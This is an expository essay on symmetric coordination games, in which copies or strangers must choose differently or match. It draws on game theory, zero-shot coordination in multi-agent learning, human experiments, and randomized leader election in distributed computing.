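A web search by one reader found 4,090 pages with "spades, hearts, diamonds, clubs" and 2,950 with the opposite order, or about 58% and 42%. If each player takes its order from one of these pages at random, they agree with probability

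0.581² + 0.419² ≈ 0.513

Using the suits then earns the players about 13 cents more, on average, than the $5 they could expect from flipping coins. Their chance of winning follows the same formula as for copies who use private coins to choose between two winning policies, and it never falls below one half. Two players drawn independently from the same population therefore can't do worse, on average, by following their own orderings than by flipping coins. They can do worse if the order depends on which suit a player holds. For example, if everyone lists their own suit first, both players take A every time and lose.

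Even a slight majority can be enough to win if both players know about it. A player who always puts spades first agrees with a random page 58% of the time, but two players who have seen the counts and expect each other to follow the majority always win. Not everyone has to agree on an ordering, as one reader remarked, but the two players do, as another replied.

A further suggestion was to consider where the other player might come from. Suppose there is a probability c that the players share a culture and follow the same standard ordering, and that the other player otherwise picks an ordering at random. Then

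q = c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

so any chance of a shared culture makes the standard ordering better than a coin. If the players have no culture in common, the game is close to pure chance. A reader imagined showing an aardvark and a wapiti to an English speaker and to someone in China who knew no English, and paying them for picking different animals.

If the players have different programs and can read each other's, they could use a difference between the programs to choose differently, which exact copies cannot do. For example, the player with the shorter program could take A. But the players would still need to agree on that rule, or find it by reading what the other program does, so reading each other's programs would not by itself remove the difficulty, as some readers thought it would.

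### A partner who is partly alike

Now suppose that the players have no labels. The other player isn't a copy of the agent but thinks in a similar way. As a simple model, let the other player mirror the agent's choice with probability r, and otherwise pick A or B at random. If the agent chooses directly, it loses whenever the other player mirrors it and wins half of the remaining cases, so

Chance of winning by choosing directly = (1 − r)/2

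Chance of winning with a private coin = 1/2

The coin is therefore worth r/2 of the prize. With a $10 prize, it is worth $5 against an exact copy (r = 1) and nothing against a stranger whose choice is independent. If r is 0.2, choosing directly wins $4 on average and flipping a coin wins $5, so the agent should pay up to $1 for a coin. A CDT agent would disagree, because it holds the other player's choice fixed.

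The players with suits won with probability (1 + c)/2. Being alike helped them because they needed to agree on a policy, but it hurts players who have no labels. The coin also adds r/2 to the chance of survival in Newbomb's Parabox if Omega's accuracy is (1 + r)/2, the rate at which this partner matches the agent.

Only one player needs to toss a coin. An agent who chooses by a fair, private coin toss will differ from the other player half the time, whatever the other player does. The agent can therefore use the coin without knowing r or trusting the other player to have understood the problem. Choosing directly is better only if the players tend to differ, like siblings who each avoid doing what the other does.

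### Estimating the likeness

The agent has to estimate r to decide how much to pay for a coin, but there is no accepted measure of logical correlation. The simplest evidence is how often pairs of similar players matched in earlier games. If they matched in a proportion m of those games, then r = 2m − 1. For example, 60% matches gives an r of 0.2.

Without a record, the agent can treat its own inclination as evidence of how similar players lean. Suppose it thinks the proportion who lean towards A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If it then notices that it leans towards A itself, the probability that another such player does too rises from 1/2 to 2/3, by Laplace's rule of succession. If the players act on these leanings, r is 1/3, and tossing a coin instead raises the agent's expected winnings by a sixth of the prize.

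The agent would then win two times in three by going against its leaning, provided the other player followed its own. But if both reason this way and reverse their choices, they match as often as before. The agent needs to know how often the final choices match, which may differ from how often the first inclinations do. The range of entries in Hofstadter's Luring Lottery suggests that having read the same argument isn't much evidence of a high r either.

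A single number can also leave out useful information. If 70% of players pick A, two players chosen at random match 58% of the time, so r is 0.16 and a player relying on r alone would toss a coin. But a player who knows that most others pick A can pick B and win 70% of the time, instead of 50% with the coin. This advantage lasts only while other players don't act on the same information.

### What players can work out from the structure

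Players who share no names or habits can still reason about the structure of the game. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2017) investigates how much this reasoning helps them in win-lose coordination games, where every combination of choices makes the players all win or all lose. The players know the rules and know that everyone wants to win, but their reasoning must give the same answer even if the players or choices are renamed.

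Players who reason alike can sometimes choose differently without a convention, because other differences between them, such as the tools they carry, give them different roles. In one example, three robbers want to steal a cake from a bakery. Casper has a crowbar to open the front door, Jonathan has a lantern, which they need in the dark basement, and Jesper has the ladder they need to reach the cake. A constable scatters them before they have decided which way to go in. Casper's crowbar is useful only at the front door, so he does best to go there, and Jonathan does best to go to the basement for the same reason. Jesper then gets the cake whichever entrance he chooses.

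Other games require a rule that Goranko and colleagues base on symmetry. In the next table, one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The numbers are only for the reader.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | Win | Lose | Lose | Lose |
| **Row 2** | Lose | Win | Win | Lose |
| **Row 3** | Lose | Lose | Lose | Win |
| **Row 4** | Lose | Lose | Lose | Win |

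Row 2 looks attractive to one player because it wins against two columns, and Column 4 looks attractive to the other because it wins against two rows. The two choices are structurally equivalent, which means that swapping the players and renaming their choices can turn Row 2 into Column 4 without changing the game. But the players lose if one chooses Row 2 and the other chooses Column 4.

In a two-player game, a choice generates what Goranko and colleagues call a "bad player symmetry" if the other player has a structurally equivalent choice that loses against it. Their rule is never to make such a choice if there is an alternative. The rule excludes Row 2 and Column 4, which lose together, because any reason one player has for picking Row 2 is equally a reason for the other to pick Column 4. It also excludes Rows 3 and 4, which are equivalent to Columns 2 and 3 and lose against them. Only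 Row 1 and Column 1 remain, and together they win.

The argument resembles superrationality, but it applies to players with different options, who must act for the same reasons rather than take the same action. Goranko and colleagues also justify it on the grounds that a player should at least be able to win if she had to fill both roles herself.

The rule doesn't help in the choose-differently game. Without the names A and B, each player has two choices, each of which wins against one of the other player's choices and loses against the other. Since all four choices are structurally equivalent and each can lose, the rule excludes them all. Goranko and colleagues prove that no method that ignores names can guarantee a win here. The same is true of the earlier matching pennies game, which differs from this one only in the names. The researchers suggest that players who can't be sure of winning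 should choose probabilities that give them the best chance, but leave this question and games of choosing differently for later work.

Principles can also conflict. Suppose each player has three choices. The first wins only if the other player also picks the first, while the second and third each win if the other player picks either the second or the third. A player who wants to win with as many of the other player's choices as possible avoids the first. A player who looks for the simplest solution takes the first, because it belongs to the only winning pair that shares no choice with another winning pair. The players win if they follow the same principle and lose if they follow different ones. Goranko and colleagues doubt that either principle is purely rational, and conclude that the boundary between reason and convention is uncertain.

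### Agents that train separately

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem in training agents to cooperate with partners they have never met, which they call zero-shot coordination. Agents usually learn by self-play, in which the partners train together, and can develop habits that only those partners understand.

Treutlein and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers. They get 1 if they both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. In self-play, each pair settles on one of the nine better levers. Two agents from separate pairs who don't share labels for the levers match one time in nine, so they average about 0.11.

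In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play, which randomly swaps equivalent actions for each agent during training. Agents then can't rely on a habit such as "pull the third lever", so they learn to choose the 0.9 lever, which they can recognise however the levers are labelled. Treutlein and colleagues found a game where this method is not enough.

In that game, two agents each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They get 1 for pulling the same lever and −1 for pulling different ones. After the first round, each sees what the other did. With no shared labels, they have to choose at random at first, and again in the second round if they fail to match. If they match, they can be sure of matching again, but there are two ways to do it: both can repeat their first choice, or both can switch.

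Each policy has an expected payoff of ½ if both agents follow it. The first round has an expected payoff of 0. Half the time the agents match in that round and then get 1 in the second. Otherwise the second round also has an expected payoff of 0. If the agents match in the first round but then one repeats and the other switches, they always lose the second.

| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
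|---|---|---|
| **Agent repeats** | ½ | −½ |
| **Agent switches** | −½ | ½ |

Both policies are optimal under other-play. In the experiments, training produced each one about equally often, so separately trained agents often failed when paired. As in the numbered game, the players need to adopt the same policy, but these agents have no shared way to break the tie. Renaming one agent's levers turns this into a game of choosing differently, with the same difficulty.

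Treutlein and colleagues proposed adding a tie-breaking rule to other-play. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with a function that all the designers share, and keeps the one with the highest score. In their experiments, the function was a neural network randomly initialized from a fixed seed. When the agents chose among up to 32 policies, separately trained partners came close to the best possible payoff. The researchers also proved that the method is an optimal solution to their formal version of the problem.

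Even so, Treutlein and colleagues found this unsatisfactory, because designers who agree on a seed have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination is supposed to do without. A shared preference for simplicity would be more acceptable, and would favour repeating over switching. But some ties have no natural solution. In another of their games, the optimal policies appoint one agent to switch levers if the first round fails, and the choice of agent seems arbitrary. They would rather have both agents choose at random, although this scores worse on the formal problem. They suggest letting designers share general ideas but not seeds, parameters or code, and admit that the line is vague.

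Goranko and colleagues meet the same difficulty in their theory. They construct one method that wins every game that any name-blind method can win. A player using it writes the game out as strings of binary digits in every possible order and works from the smallest string. The method does not depend on names, as they require, but two strangers would have no reason to think of it independently. Goranko and colleagues call such rules "structural conventions".

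### People choosing between four boxes

People who play the choose-differently game are not copies of each other, but they reason somewhat alike. *Naive Strategies in Competitive Games* (Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller, 1997) studied a version with four options in a row, with labels such as "polite", "rude", "honest" and "friendly". Both players won a prize if they chose different options and nothing if they chose the same one. *The lottery player's fallacy* (Wolff, 2021) combined these results with data from later experiments.

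In the only equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each player chooses each option with probability 25%, and they win 75% of the time. The table shows what people did. The first two rows come from the 49 players in the original experiment, and the third combines that experiment with later ones, for a total of 442 players. The last column gives the chance that two players drawn at random would win, calculated from the shares.

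| Labels, in order | Share choosing each option | Two random players differ |
|---|---|---|
| polite, rude, honest, friendly | 28%, 20%, 32%, 20% | 74% |
| hate, detest, love, dislike | 16%, 29%, 26%, 29% | 74% |
| A, B, A, A | 18%, 21%, 38%, 24% | 73% |

With only 49 players, a share would often move by six percentage points by chance, so the first two rows could be mostly luck. The preference for the third box in the last row is much too strong to be explained that way. Across all eleven sets of labels in Wolff's data, two randomly chosen players would pick different options between 71% and 74% of the time. In the earlier model, adapted to four options, this corresponds to an r between about 0.01 and 0.05. Using a fair four-sided die would have raised their chance of winning by at most four percentage points.

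People can use labels such as "A, B, A, A" when they want to match. When the goal was to choose the same box, 72% of players picked B, so two of them would match more than half the time. When the goal was to choose different boxes, the labels gave players no comparable help, though someone who knew how often the others picked each box could have done better. With the same labels, a player who picked the first box would differ from 82% of the others.

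Wolff found no clear evidence that people exploited such patterns. He proposes that players who see no strategic reason to prefer any option stop thinking about the other player and choose as they would in a lottery. He asked 140 other people, who knew that a die would select the winner, to bet on one of four boxes. When the boxes were labelled "A, B, A, A", 41% bet on the third. But the evidence for choose-differently games in general is modest, because the rank correlation between the bets and the choices in those games was 0.24, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in nine.

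According to level-k theory, a rival explanation, some people pick whatever stands out, others respond to them, and others respond to that second group. Players who reason the same way could then choose differently because they stop at different steps. *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2014) tested the theory with games of matching, choosing differently, and hide-and-seek that used the same labels, and the results did not confirm its predictions. In *"Fatal attraction" and level-k thinking in games with non-neutral frames*, Vincent Crawford, who had helped develop a level-k account of hide-and-seek, disputed what those results implied for the theory.

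Unequal prizes change how people choose. In *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, Wolff (2023) had people choose €27, €30 or €33, and they received that amount only if the other player chose a different one. The table compares the equilibrium with the choices of 168 participants and shows each amount's average payoff against those choices.

| Amount | Equilibrium | Observed | Average payoff against observed choices |
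|---|---|---|---|
| €27 | 26% | 31% | €18.63 |
| €30 | 34% | 21% | €23.70 |
| €33 | 40% | 48% | €17.16 |

The middle amount was easily the best choice, but fewer people picked it than any other amount. In all 18 versions of the experiment, people chose the second-highest amount less often than they would in equilibrium. Wolff attributes much of this to about a quarter of the players, who expected others to favour the middle option and chose the lowest amount unusually often. Many people who favoured the lowest amount called it the safe choice.

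Two players who reasoned as a team would look for the best probabilities for both to use, and would choose the three amounts about 32%, 33% and 35% of the time. Each would then expect €20.02, compared with €19.87 at the equilibrium. Wolff's claim that such players would also arrive at the equilibrium is therefore not quite right, for the same reason that copies competing for the better role do best with a fair coin.

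Experts found the pattern hard to predict. Of 80 experimental economists Wolff surveyed, 32 expected the middle amount to be the most popular, and only 16 predicted the kind of pattern he observed. The players did no better, with only about one in ten holding beliefs about the others that would have led them to the amount that paid best.

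## Copies that exchange random numbers or play again

Two copies with no numbers or other differences to tell them apart win at most half the time, because the rules don't allow them to talk. They can do better if each can send the other even one message with something random in it.

### Messages between deterministic copies

Two copies that follow the same fixed rule can exchange as many messages as they like without learning anything that distinguishes one from the other. Both run the same procedure on the same input, so each always receives the message it has just sent. If one writes "I'll take A", it receives "I'll take A" at the same moment, and if it then offers to take B, so does the other.

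The chapter *Leader Election* proves this for any number of identical processors in a ring. With two processors, electing a leader is the same task as choosing differently, since the leader can take A and the other B. All the processors start in the same state. If they are in the same state when a round begins, they send and receive the same messages and do the same calculation, so they are also in the same state when it ends. They therefore never differ, and if one declares itself leader, all do.

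This proof assumes that the processors work in step. Dana Angluin had proved a more general result in 1980. In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh explain it with a ring of four processors. If messages can take different times to arrive, neighbours may fall out of step, but each processor can still always be in the same state as the one opposite. If one decides that it is the leader, the one opposite decides the same, and the ring has two leaders. The processors can avoid this only by never deciding. Angluin concluded that no single program can pick exactly one leader in finite time in rings of every size.

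In practice, processors might come to differ because one message happens to arrive before another, but a program can't rely on this. The shape of the network can also make them differ, as in a line of three processors, where only the middle one has two neighbors. Aspnes's *Leader election* explains that Angluin's result applies to rings when the processors start without distinct identities.

### Exchanging random numbers

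Messages become useful once the copies have private coins. Each copy tosses its coin k times, writes the results as a k-digit binary number, and sends it to the other. The copy with the larger number takes A and the other takes B. These numbers serve the same purpose as the ones Omega withheld. It would work equally well for the copy with the larger number to take B, so the copies also need to choose the same rule, which they can do in the same way as the numbered copies.

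The two strings are different with probability

1 − 2^(−k)

If each copy tosses a coin ten times, the two sequences differ in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, or more than 99.9% of the time. If the sequences match, each copy can toss once more and use the result to choose between A and B without sending it. This wins half of the remaining cases, so when each copy sends k tosses, the overall chance of winning is 1 − 2^(−(k+1)). That is 50% with no exchange and 75% with one toss each.

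The copies could also keep exchanging coin tosses until their results differ, which takes two exchanges on average but has no fixed limit. Itai and Rodeh describe the same choice for processors in a ring, where a program either has a chance of giving the wrong result or might run forever.

None of this works if the copies share their random numbers, because they then send each other identical strings.

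With n copies, each string must differ from all the others if every copy is to have a different role. The second copy must avoid one string, the third must avoid two, and so on, so the probability that all n are different is

(1 − 1/2^k) × (1 − 2/2^k) × … × (1 − (n − 1)/2^k)

| Tosses by each copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.9% | 72.0% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
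| 20 | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.98% |

Twenty players who must all pick different options win about once in 43 million attempts if they can't communicate. If each player tosses a coin ten times and they share the results in one round of messages, their chance rises to at least 83%. They need more tosses than two copies do because any of the 190 pairs of players might get the same sequence. Doubling the number of players roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so each player needs two more tosses to keep the chance of winning about the same.

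Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen derive this formula in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026). They credit the protocol to a 2005 paper by Case and co-authors, which showed that random bits let identical agents coordinate, with a limited chance of failure, where fixed rules cannot.

Patil and colleagues also claim that players who send k bits each can't do better than the formula. Their proof assumes that two players with the same string always collide, but such players can still toss private coins. Two copies that do this raise their chance of winning from 1 − 2^(−k) to 1 − 2^(−(k+1)). The formula gives the probability that all the players' strings differ, which is slightly less than the best chance of winning.

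When A is worth more than B, a selfish player who isn't a copy has a reason to cheat by reporting the largest possible number. The players can prevent this, as in Istrate's program, by each also tossing a coin and using the two results together to decide whether the player with the larger or smaller number gets A.

Announcing which role one wants works less well. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) discusses a 1987 model by the economist Joseph Farrell, in which two players make simultaneous announcements before playing for unequal prizes. The better role goes to the first player to claim it when the other doesn't, so both players claim it most of the time. They can't be certain of coordinating, however many rounds of talk they have.

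### Electing a leader in a ring

Itai and Rodeh designed a program for a ring of *n* identical processors that each have a private source of random numbers. All the processors are active at first. In each phase, if *a* processors are active, each of them becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Every candidate sends a token around the ring, and all the processors count the tokens that pass, so by the end of the phase they all know how many candidates there were. If there was only one, it becomes the leader. If there were several, only they remain active for the next phase. If there were none, the same processors try again.

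With twenty processors, the first phase is the same as rolling Hofstadter's twenty-sided die in the Platonia dilemma, and it produces exactly one candidate about 38% of the time. Platonia's players get only one attempt, but if Hofstadter told them how many telegrams had arrived and let them try again by the same procedure, they would almost certainly succeed before long. Itai and Rodeh prove that the average number of phases is 2 for two processors and approaches about 2.44 as the ring grows. A larger ring needs hardly any more phases, though each phase takes longer because the tokens have further to travel.

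A faster version also uses the processors' positions. Each processor sends a token with probability 1/n and records the steps at which tokens pass it. The records all describe the same circular pattern from different starting points. Unless the pattern repeats around the ring, every record is different, and the processor whose record comes first in a fixed order becomes the leader. In a large ring, choosing a leader this way takes about 1.58 phases on average. The records also put all the processors in order, so the processors can win the stricter game in which every player needs a different option.

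The processors need a count of how many are in the ring. In a ring of twice the size, the two halves might draw the same random numbers, and then every processor would receive the same messages as in the smaller ring. Itai and Rodeh show that processors can compute the size with certainty if they are given a number N such that the size is at least N but less than 2N, which rules out this kind of doubling. Without such a number, no program that is sure to stop can keep its chance of error below a fixed limit for every ring.

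### Playing again instead of talking

If the copies can't send messages, but Omega runs the game many times and tells them the result of each round, each choice between A and B works as a one-bit message. Each copy can choose by tossing a private coin until the two choices differ, and the copies can then use that result to assign their roles for the remaining rounds. The first win takes two rounds on average.

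The chance that they have not yet won after t rounds is 2^(−t), so over T rounds they can expect to lose

½ + ¼ + … + 2^(−T) = 1 − 2^(−T)

rounds, which is always less than one. At $10 a round, twenty rounds are worth about $190 to each copy, compared with $100 if they tossed coins every time. Deterministic copies gain nothing from playing again, because they match in the first round, remember the same result and match again.

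Once the copies have chosen differently, one remembers "I picked A and the other picked B", and the other remembers the reverse. These memories are different inputs, like the numbers 1 and 2. Kuzmics and colleagues explain that players who share a strategy must choose each option with the same probability as long as their histories match, but can act differently once their histories differ. They still share the strategy, so each must respond to a given history as the other would.

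With more than two players, the number of rounds they need to win depends on how much they see after each round. Suppose three copies choose among three options and win only if all their choices differ. If they learn only whether they have won, they have a 2/9 chance of winning each round and need 4.5 rounds on average.

If the three copies can see everyone's choices, they can settle their roles one at a time. Two thirds of the time, exactly two of them make the same choice in the first round. The third copy can then keep its option while the other two toss coins to choose between the remaining two. The first win takes 2.625 rounds on average with this plan.

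### Keeping roles or taking turns

After two copies have chosen differently, they can go on winning by keeping their roles or by swapping them every round. Crawford and Haller's *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990) studies how players with identical preferences can use such a precedent. It assumes that players in indistinguishable positions must use the same strategy, and that each player must treat indistinguishable options alike. Among the strategies that meet these conditions, the players use the one with the highest payoff. Crawford and Haller show that this strategy can be an equilibrium at every stage of the game, so that no player would gain by departing from it alone.

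The economist V. Bhaskar applied their argument to a choose-differently game that lasts two rounds. The players toss coins in the first round. If they differ, they can be sure of differing again, and if they match, they toss again. Their chance of winning the second round is therefore

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

But in *Breaking the Symmetry*, Bhaskar (1997) argued that this solution has its own coordination problem, because nothing in the rules favours keeping roles over swapping them. The table shows how many of the two rounds the players can expect to win.

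| | Other player keeps | Other player swaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player keeps** | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| **Player swaps** | 0.75 | 1.25 |

(Bhaskar's table has 1.5 in place of 1.25, which doesn't fit the ¾ chance he gives for the second round.) If each player picks one of the two conventions at random, they win one round on average, which is no better than tossing coins in both rounds. The separately trained agents in the two-round lever game failed for the same reason when one repeated its choice and the other switched.

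Goyal and Janssen (1996) took the objection further in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* They argued that more experience doesn't remove the difficulty, because any finite series of rounds fits infinitely many patterns, so two rational players could look at the same record and predict different next rounds. They concluded that players need an existing convention before they can learn another.

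This objection is strong when the players are strangers but much weaker when they are copies, who can rely on each other to continue a pattern in the same way. But the copies must choose "keep" or "swap" as a complete rule, because an agent that considered only its own history could fail as UDT1 did with the numbered copies.

Bhaskar found that a small conflict of interest can settle whether ordinary players keep or swap roles after they first choose differently. Suppose A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, the game lasts two rounds, and each player treats the other's strategy as fixed. If the players expect to keep their roles, whoever gets A first will win 4 in total and the other will win 2. Both then pick A with probability 5/7 in the first round, and they differ only 41% of the time. If they expect to swap, each will win 3 in total whoever gets A first, so both pick A with probability 1/2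 and they differ half the time. Both prefer to swap, because swapping is worth about 1.83 to each player and keeping about 1.62.

The argument doesn't apply to copies who choose one strategy for both of them. Whichever convention they plan to follow, they toss fair coins because this gives them the best chance of differing, and each expects 1.875. Taking turns makes their winnings more equal but doesn't raise the average.

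### Taking turns in the laboratory

Kuzmics and colleagues tested repeated play with students at Caltech. In the two-player sessions, 62 students played ten matches each, with a new random and anonymous partner each time. Both players got nothing in a round if they chose the same role. If they chose differently, one got 30 points and the other got 10, except in one session where the lower payoff was 1. Some matches lasted twenty rounds, while others had a one-in-twelve chance of ending after each round.

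Until a pair first chose differently, the students chose the better role 49% to 73% of the time, depending on the session. At those rates, two players would differ in 40% to 50% of rounds, close to the maximum for players with the same strategy. After their first success, pairs won 93% of the remaining rounds. In 81% of cases, they took turns perfectly until the match ended.

If early winnings are worth more than later ones, simple turn-taking slightly favours whoever has the better role first. A more equal order gives the better role to players 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and so on, each time repeating the whole sequence so far with the players swapped. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that when players are patient enough, this order divides the winnings more evenly than any pattern that repeats at fixed intervals. In one session, they encouraged players to use it by showing each pair the running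 difference between their totals, but 74% of pairs still took simple turns from their first success onwards.

Groups of three found it harder to stay coordinated. After their first success, they won 34% of the remaining rounds if they saw only their own payoffs, and 68% if they could also see what the others had chosen. Choosing at random would have won 22%. Groups that rotated through all three roles always moved from the lowest payoff to the highest. The buttons were also in that order from left to right, so the players may have been following either the payoffs or the button positions.

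These results show that strangers can settle on the same pattern after a first success, even though many patterns would fit it. They are less informative about the original game, because unequal prizes gave the students a reason to take turns. With equal prizes, keeping their choices and swapping them would be equally good, so strangers would need some other shared habit to choose between the two.

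### Neural networks that share a policy

Machine-learning researchers call this problem the XOR game, and they encounter it when they train a team of agents with one shared neural network. Sharing the network makes training more efficient but turns the agents into copies. Patil and colleagues credit Fu and co-authors with showing in 2022 that two agents with a shared deterministic policy always choose the same action in this game, so they earn nothing however long they train.

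In their preprint, Patil and colleagues propose a method called Diamond Attention. At every step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the others. The network's "attention" mechanism weights each piece of information an agent receives, and a mask excludes agents whose numbers are smaller than its own. The agent with the largest number ignores all the others, while the agent with the smallest takes all of them into account. The same network can then produce different actions for different agents.

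Patil and colleagues compared this method with six standard ones and with the Multi-Agent Transformer, in which agents act in a fixed order and each can respond to the actions before its own. They tested every method with greedy agents, which always take the action their policy makes most probable, and with sampling agents, which choose at random according to the policy's probabilities. The table shows the share of games each method won when it trained and played with the same number of agents.

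| Method | 2 agents, greedy | 2 agents, sampling | 3 agents, greedy | 3 agents, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard methods | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Multi-Agent Transformer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Diamond Attention | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The standard methods do exactly as well as indistinguishable copies that have private sources of randomness when the methods sample their actions, and exactly as well as indistinguishable copies without them when the methods act greedily.

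The Multi-Agent Transformer wins because its fixed order amounts to numbering the agents. Patil and colleagues object that identical agents without a central organiser would first have to agree on an order, which is the same problem. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply when a designer can supply the order.

Diamond Attention relies on the broadcast, which lets the agents see one another's random numbers before they act. The preprint describes them as taking on roles "without explicit communication", but the method doesn't show that networks can win the game without communicating. Its perfect score is to be expected when agents exchange random numbers with so many digits that ties almost never happen.

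Randomness that the agents don't use to rank themselves is not enough. Patil and colleagues replaced the mask with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The agents again scored 0 when they chose greedily and 0.5 when they sampled.

The network also failed to learn a rule that works for larger teams. After training with two agents and three options, Diamond Attention scored 0 with three agents in both modes, whereas choosing at random would have won 22% of the time. The Multi-Agent Transformer scored 0 in the same test when greedy and 0.44 when sampling. Diamond Attention also failed to learn the game with five agents and five options. Patil and colleagues attribute this partly to how rarely agents win that game by chance at first (less than 4% of the time), which gives the network few successes to learn from. A programmer could avoid the problem by writing the rule directly,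 so that the agents rank the random numbers and each takes the option that matches its rank.
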